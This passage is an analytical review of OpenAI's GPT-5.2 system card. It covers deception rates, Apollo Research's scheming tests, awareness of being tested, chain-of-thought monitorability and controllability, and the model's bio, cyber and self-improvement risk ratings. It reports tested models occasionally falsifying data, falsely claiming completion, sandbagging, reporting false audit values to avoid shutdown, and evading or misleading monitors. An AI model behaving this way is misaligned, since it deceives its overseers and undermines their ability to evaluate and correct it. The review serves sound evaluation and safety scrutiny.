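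OpenAI's explanation for the coding result is harder to check. In some jobs, the task didn't match the code the model was given, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole codebase from scratch. OpenAI called this "arguably benign" because the model was trying in good faith to do the job instead of falsely claiming success. If the model told the user what it had done, its reply was not deceptive under OpenAI's own definition, and the grader was wrong to count it. OpenAI's explanation is weaker if the model didn't tell the user. OpenAI did not report a rate without these jobs, so they may account for all of the eight-point rise or only a little of it.

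A change in definition can have an effect that large. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes how Apollo Research tightened its definition of deception for one impossible coding task. GPT-5's deception rate on that task fell from 57% to 2.1%, with no change to the model.

Mowshowitz concludes from the December table that OpenAI had concentrated on training for common tasks, while "the baseline deceptiveness problem has gotten modestly worse". If this is right, GPT-5.2 had learned to be honest in familiar situations without becoming generally reluctant to make things up, and unusual tests revealed this. The scores fit this explanation, since they improved a lot in real traffic but declined on missing images and coding.

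The impossible tasks are an imperfect measure of the baseline, however, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks of this kind. It disabled tools, removed content from requests and set unworkable coding jobs, then rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. GPT-5's low scores therefore partly reflect practice, and the later rise on missing images may mean that the effect of that training had faded or that OpenAI had given it less weight. OpenAI did not say whether it repeated the training for GPT-5.2. Either way, the honesty that GPT-5 learned on these tasks did not carry over reliably to its successors. Gains in real traffic could also be temporary. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 misstated what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2.

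### Apollo Research's tests for scheming

Apollo Research looked for a more serious kind of dishonesty, scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers or users would not approve of. OpenAI reported that when Apollo gave GPT-5.2 Thinking an explicit goal, the model occasionally falsified data, pretended to have completed a task or underperformed on purpose. In these tests, it rarely subverted its developers covertly and never attempted sabotage or self-preservation. Apollo judged it about as capable of scheming, and as inclined to scheme, as other recent leading models, including GPT-5.1 Thinking, and concluded that it was unlikely to be able to cause catastrophic harm through scheming.

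The card gives no rates, but Apollo's results for GPT-5 give an idea of what "occasionally" can mean. Across 24 test environments, Apollo found covert actions in an average of 2.46% of GPT-5's runs, compared with 5.12% of o3's. In one environment, the model had to report measurements to an auditor and could falsify them to keep regulators from shutting its organisation down. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs with a mildly worded goal, and in 21% when the instructions added that nothing else mattered. Such rates depend heavily on how the tester words the task, so "broadly comparable" is hard to interpret without the numbers.

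Apollo also noted that GPT-5.2 might be more aware of being tested than some earlier OpenAI models. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass the test but could still misbehave in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models.

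Williams and colleagues later measured the problem in GPT-5.2, using a suite of scheming tests developed by researchers from Apollo and OpenAI. In 26.8% of the test runs, the model's chain of thought showed that it believed it was in an alignment test, compared with 0.018% of cases in real traffic. The rate varied widely between tests. One test supplied more than half of the runs and had a rate of about 44%, while eight of the fifteen tests had a rate of zero. But a model may recognize a test without saying so in its chain of thought. When Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify the transcripts, it identified almost every scheming test as a test.

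It is less clear whether this awareness makes models behave better. Apollo first reported that GPT-5 was less deceptive in runs where it recognised an alignment test. After improving its graders, Apollo found that differences between the environments explained the pattern, and that most individual environments showed no significant relationship. For GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues used monitors to assess whether thoughts about tests and oversight had affected the model's decisions, and found much more influence in the scheming tests than in real traffic.

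Apollo's results are therefore stronger evidence that GPT-5.2 rarely schemed in the tests than that it would rarely scheme elsewhere. The conclusion about catastrophic harm is somewhat better supported because it concerns the model's abilities as well as its inclinations. A model can't hide an ability just by behaving well. It would have to underperform deliberately, and Apollo did occasionally see GPT-5.2 do that when doing so served its goal.

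### Reading the chain of thought

OpenAI's traffic figures and much of the work on test awareness rely on a model's chain of thought revealing what it is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why it often does. On hard tasks, current models need the chain of thought as working memory, because they cannot carry out a long series of dependent steps without writing some down. On easier tasks, they often reason openly even though they don't need to. The second reason is weaker, because a model may leave out an incriminating step that it can perform without writing it down.

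"Chain of Thought Monitorability" also warned that this kind of oversight is fragile. More reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from readable English, and training a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning could teach it to hide the rest. The paper urged developers to publish monitorability results in system cards once credible tests existed. Several OpenAI employees, including Mark Chen, co-wrote it.

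OpenAI published such results for GPT-5.2 in the chapter it added in April 2026. It used a suite of 13 tests in 24 environments that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI had published in December 2025, with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. The score, called g-mean², is the share of cases with the relevant behaviour that the monitor flags (the true positive rate) multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves unflagged (the true negative rate). A monitor with rates of 80% and 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores zero because its true negative rate is zero.

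OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking's overall monitorability was "somewhat lower" than GPT-5 Thinking's. A monitor that could read the chain of thought was still much more informative than one that saw only the model's actions. The decline was concentrated in two groups of tests, Memory and Sandbagging, but GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 on one group of health questions.

In the Memory tests, the monitor raised many more false alarms. OpenAI's staff read the cases and found that the model had often openly used a planted hint in its reasoning, as the monitor reported. The test scored these reports as wrong because a separate grader had decided that the hint had not changed the final answer. Much of the decline may therefore be a grading problem, though OpenAI could not rule out that the model sometimes exaggerated its use of the hint.

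The result for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, is more worrying because the monitor missed many more true cases. The misses appeared genuine when OpenAI's staff examined them. In one example, the model's reasoning includes a clear statement that it should not use a hint, yet the hint still makes a wrong answer more likely. A monitor that reads only the reasoning can't detect this effect.

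These misses could also make the 1.6% deception rate too low, because a model that is harder to monitor can look more honest than it is. If the monitor's precision stayed the same, a fall in recall from 84% to about 64% would erase GPT-5.2's advantage over GPT-5. Recall would have to fall to about 17% to erase the advantage over GPT-5.1, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the overall decline as modest.

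OpenAI found the same Memory problem in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It decided to drop the Memory test from future cards until it had improved the grading, along with a scheming test whose monitor and grader checked for different things. Dropping a test is sensible if it measured the wrong thing, but it leaves a gap in the record until there is a replacement. GPT-5.4's overall score was slightly better than GPT-5.2's, and sandbagging was not among the groups with substantial declines.

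The chapter also covers controllability, a model's ability to shape its own chain of thought on request. A model that does this well might also be able to hide its reasoning from a monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes the test, CoT-Control, which pairs more than 13,000 problems with instructions about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. None of the 13 models in the study complied more than 15.4% of the time. Many noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instructions, then kept breaking them. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the academic paper on the test, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which complied only 5% of the time with instructions like reasoning about genetics without the word "chromosome".

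According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 followed instructions about the style of its reasoning in just 0.2% of chains that were 10,000 characters long. This is reassuring for long, difficult tasks, though following a style instruction is only a proxy for being able to hide a bad intention. The results for short reasoning are less reassuring, because GPT-5.2's control was relatively high on chains of up to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and its chains in the Memory and Sandbagging tests were notably shorter than GPT-5's. Korbak and colleagues' argument implies a weakness of this kind, since a model that needs little written reasoning for a task can misbehave without leaving much for a monitor to read.

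## How dangerous did OpenAI judge GPT-5.2 to be, and does the evidence support it?

OpenAI treated GPT-5.2 Thinking as High in biology and chemistry, and concluded that the GPT-5.2 models did not have "a plausible chance" of reaching High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The biology rating was a reasonable precaution, and the tests support the conclusion on self-improvement fairly well. They also support a rating below High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI's wording was stronger than the evidence justified.

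The thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers only severe harm. OpenAI defines this as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model below the High threshold could still help someone cause a good deal of lesser harm.

### Biology and chemistry

A model reaches High in this category if it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. The rating was precautionary, as it had been for GPT-5, because OpenAI considered the models "on the cusp" of being able to give such help. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI explained that it applied High safeguards early mainly to prepare for more capable versions. Missing safeguards could also contribute to many deaths, which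 is much worse than blocking some legitimate questions unnecessarily.

The four biology tests in the GPT-5.2 card compare the model with experts on laboratory questions.

| Test | What it measures | Expert baselines | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Explaining problems in laboratory work | Median 22.1% | Above the median |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions | Correcting errors in published procedures | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Below both |
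| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in print | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two, or 83.33% if refusals count as passes |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 80th percentile 36.4% | Best of the models tested, 3 points above GPT-5.1 Thinking |

The results are mixed, and none of the tests involved a novice. A model could outscore virologists on written questions and still be unable to guide a beginner through practical work, or score below experts and still help a beginner a great deal. We can't tell from the scores whether GPT-5.2 had crossed the threshold, which is a good reason to apply the safeguards anyway.

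Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.2 did worse on the tacit-knowledge test but omits the reason, which was that it refused more questions than earlier models. Its score of 83.33% is an upper limit, because it assumes that the model would have answered every refused question correctly. GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding version that OpenAI released a week later, gives a better idea of the model's knowledge because it refused or only partly answered 0.1% of the questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It scored four points below the 77% that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored in November, or about 73%. GPT-5.2 Thinking therefore probably did worse mostly because it refused more questions.

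OpenAI's figures for this test seem slightly inconsistent. In February 2026 it reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking had refused or only partly answered 30% of the questions. Subtracting 30 points from 83.33% leaves about 53%, which is below the 63% that OpenAI said every model had beaten. Some of the partial answers may have contained the right choice, or OpenAI may have run the test again. The discrepancy did not affect the rating, because OpenAI says it counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

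A more direct way to deal with refusals is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. The GPT-5.2 card mentions only prompting and scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) as ways to bring out its full ability. Refusals can hide abilities that someone could still use by getting round the model's safety training. In SecureBio's long-form and agent tests, the ordinary GPT-5 refused every prompt, while the helpful-only version scored 82.5% on one of the tests. However, removing refusals can also damage a model. On one set of static questions, the helpful-only GPT-5 scored 42.9% and the ordinary version 53.7%.

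OpenAI also left out a set of long-form questions about biological risk that appears in the GPT-5 card and in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had refused to answer any of them, so the test did not measure its knowledge. Dropping the test makes sense if OpenAI had no helpful-only version of GPT-5.2 to test, but these questions covered the process of creating a threat more directly than the rest of the evaluation.

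These gaps matter little for the High rating, which OpenAI gave anyway, but they matter more for the Critical rating. A model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The GPT-5.2 card includes no explicit judgment on whether the model reaches Critical.

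### Cybersecurity

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It could do this by automating either complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI examined past incidents that caused severe harm in these ways and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the damage or avoid detection.

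OpenAI used three tests related to these skills. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model must get past a program's security to find a hidden piece of text, and OpenAI measures whether it succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. CVE-Bench measures how often the model finds and exploits real flaws in web applications on a single attempt. The cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must combine several steps to reach a goal.

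OpenAI considers excellent results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Capture-the-flag challenges test isolated skills along preset paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the cyber range lacks the defences and clutter of a real network, so a model could pass all three and still fail against a well-protected target. Because all three are necessary, falling clearly short on any one rules out High. But OpenAI has not published the passing scores, so readers can't tell how far below them GPT-5.2 was.

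GPT-5.2 Thinking passed six of the nine network scenarios and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed seven. This is weak evidence that the models differ in ability, because a pass requires only one success in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass a scenario 56% of the time. On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 8 points above GPT-5.1 Thinking and 11 points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a gap of fewer than four of the 34 challenges that OpenAI ran. On the capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.2 Thinking beat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 82% to 76% by Mowshowitz's reading of the chart.

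CVE-Bench gives the clearest support for a rating below High. In November, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max too inconsistent on that test to qualify for High, and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored lower.

By contrast, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored much higher than earlier models on Irregular's single-task challenges. It succeeded 83% of the time in vulnerability research and exploitation, 100% in simulated network attacks and 73% in evading detection, at an average cost per success of $3.70 to $12.90. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 41%, 37% and 43% in November, and GPT-5 had scored 35%, 49% and 51% in August. But the test conditions differed, so the size of the real improvement is uncertain. Irregular gave GPT-5 only 50 turns per challenge and GPT-5.2 up to 1,000, and it had not made full use of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's ability to work on long tasks.

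For the two earlier models, OpenAI had also published Irregular's interpretation that they would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. One of Irregular's main reasons was that the models had solved none of the hard challenges. The GPT-5.2 card reports the success rates but doesn't interpret them or break them down by difficulty, and Mowshowitz did not find the evaluation useful. In the GPT-5.4 card of March 2026, OpenAI reported results that imply GPT-5.2 Thinking had solved four of Irregular's five hard challenges, so Irregular's earlier reason for reassurance did not apply to it.

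### AI self-improvement

Under the framework, a model counts as High for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI shortened this to a model "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer" and said its tests ruled out GPT-5.2 being at that level.

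In the first of the four tests, OpenAI PRs, the model tries to reproduce changes that OpenAI's staff made to the company's code. MLE-Bench measures how often the model would win at least a bronze medal in 30 machine-learning competitions. In PaperBench, it tries to replicate ten AI research papers from scratch. OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of 20 real problems that each took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve.

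GPT-5.2 Thinking had the highest score so far on OpenAI PRs, at 55% compared with 53% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It scored slightly lower than that model on MLE-Bench, at 16% compared with 17%, and one point lower on PaperBench. Mowshowitz read the OpenAI PRs and MLE-Bench figures from charts.

Mowshowitz calls the fall on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, from 8% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a "big decline". He read the 3% off a chart. The test has 20 problems, so the five-point drop equals one problem. Neither score is a multiple of five, which suggests that OpenAI averaged several attempts at each problem. On average, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved fewer than two problems and GPT-5.2 Thinking fewer than one. Both were far from doing this work unaided, and the best score on the test was still only 8.33% in March 2026.

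The tests fit OpenAI's shortened definition better than the original one because they measure what a model can do alone, while the framework's threshold concerns how much it helps researchers. A model that can complete roughly half of the code changes in a test might save staff a lot of time even if it can't diagnose a failed training run. OpenAI published no measurement of how much GPT-5.2 sped up the company's own research.

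METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives some further reassurance. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people 162 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 75 to 350 minutes. It concluded that, without a sharp break in the trend, another six months of development was unlikely to produce a model that made AI researchers more than ten times faster. GPT-5.2 came out within that period. But a tenfold speed-up is far more than High requires, so a model could reach High without contradicting METR's conclusion.

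### Flat results and compaction

Mowshowitz concludes that GPT-5.2 was not dangerous, because it did not seem more capable than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. He also finds it "highly suspicious" that scores stayed flat in exactly the areas where OpenAI would want them to. Scores rose sharply elsewhere. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks in 44 occupations, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human professionals 70.9% of the time, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI tuned the model for a narrow range of common tasks without making it much more intelligent.

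GPT-5.1-Codex-Max outscored GPT-5.2 Thinking by 11 points on CVE-Bench, partly because it could use compaction. When its context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) filled up, it could condense its earlier work and continue. OpenAI let it use up to ten context windows in the cyber tests, where long command logs quickly fill a single window. The GPT-5.2 card mentions compaction when it reports the gap, which implies that GPT-5.2 Thinking took the test without it.

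GPT-5.2 Thinking did considerably better than its direct predecessor, GPT-5.1. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.1 on four of the network scenarios in November, and it passed one, while GPT-5.2 Thinking passed all four.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (18 December 2025) allows a fairer comparison, because GPT-5.2-Codex also had compaction. By then, OpenAI had added two network scenarios, for a total of 11. In the table, "chart" marks values that Mowshowitz read from charts.

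| Test | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | 76% | 82% (chart) | Best of the three |
| CVE-Bench | 80% (chart) | 69% (chart) | 87% |
| Cyber range, 11 scenarios | 9 passed | 7 passed | 8 passed |
| OpenAI PRs | 53% (chart) | 55% (chart) | Same as GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| MLE-Bench | 17% (chart) | 16% (chart) | Below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| PaperBench | One point above GPT-5.2 Thinking | One point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Best of the three |
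| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | 8% | 3% (chart) | About 8% |

GPT-5.2-Codex outscored GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on CVE-Bench, so the lack of compaction probably explains GPT-5.2 Thinking's low score there, although the extra coding training may also have helped. The lack of compaction doesn't explain the other shortfalls. GPT-5.2-Codex still trailed on MLE-Bench and the cyber range, and one of its eight passes came from an attack path that OpenAI had not intended. This gives some support to Mowshowitz's suspicion. But the tests where GPT-5.2-Codex trailed are small, and its gains on three others make it unlikely that the model had improved only at everyday office work.

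### How implausible was High?

OpenAI had been warning for weeks that a High rating in cybersecurity was close. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, dated 18 November, it said it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". Its Safety Advisory Group recommended harder tests and faster work on safeguards. On 10 December, the day before it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning and testing "as though each new model could reach" High. It also reported that capture-the-flag scores had risen from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in three months. Axios covered the warning in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

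The warnings don't contradict the GPT-5.2 card, since a company can prepare for every new model to be High and then find that a particular one isn't. But "no plausible chance" is a strong conclusion to draw from tests that OpenAI called "a lower bound" on the model's abilities. Mowshowitz quotes a user who left GPT-5.2 working in OpenAI's coding tool for 12 hours and mentioned that it behaved oddly when it compacted. If that account is right, some customers were using the model with compaction, which was apparently missing from OpenAI's tests. A week after the card, OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex more cautiously as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High.

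On 5 February 2026, eight weeks after GPT-5.2's release, OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex. As with biology, the rating was precautionary. The model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's test thresholds, so the company could not rule out High capability. It scored 90% on CVE-Bench, only three points above GPT-5.2-Codex, and passed 12 of 15 network scenarios. On 5 March, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

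Irregular saw much less difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to get the High rating. For the GPT-5.3-Codex card, it reran its single-task challenges on the older models. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100% on network attacks, 80% on vulnerability research and 53% on evasion, compared with 86%, 72% and 53% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex calls it "materially similar" to GPT-5.2. Irregular ran the two models with different software, which may have favoured one of them.

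Irregular also tested whether models could carry out multi-stage attacks. GPT-5.2 Thinking completed one of 11 such scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex completed none. GPT-5.2-Codex also completed none, according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of that model. GPT-5.4 Thinking completed five. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes this as a clear improvement over GPT-5.2 Thinking, but reports that the model was still weaker on long operations.

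GPT-5.2 may have been closer to High than OpenAI's wording implied, or OpenAI may have rated GPT-5.3-Codex High well before that model could do what the definition describes. Irregular's results are compatible with both explanations, and Irregular calls High "a conservative deployment posture". Either way, OpenAI followed its own rule in December, because GPT-5.2 Thinking had not passed all three tests. But OpenAI was overconfident in treating a model that failed those tests without compaction as one that could not plausibly pass them.

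The rating affected the safeguards. OpenAI relied on safety training for GPT-5.2 and said it was expanding its monitoring and enforcement. GPT-5.3-Codex was rated High, so the Safety Advisory Group had to find its cyber safeguards sufficient. These included a two-stage system that monitored conversations for dangerous activity, and identity checks for people who often used the model's riskier cyber capabilities.
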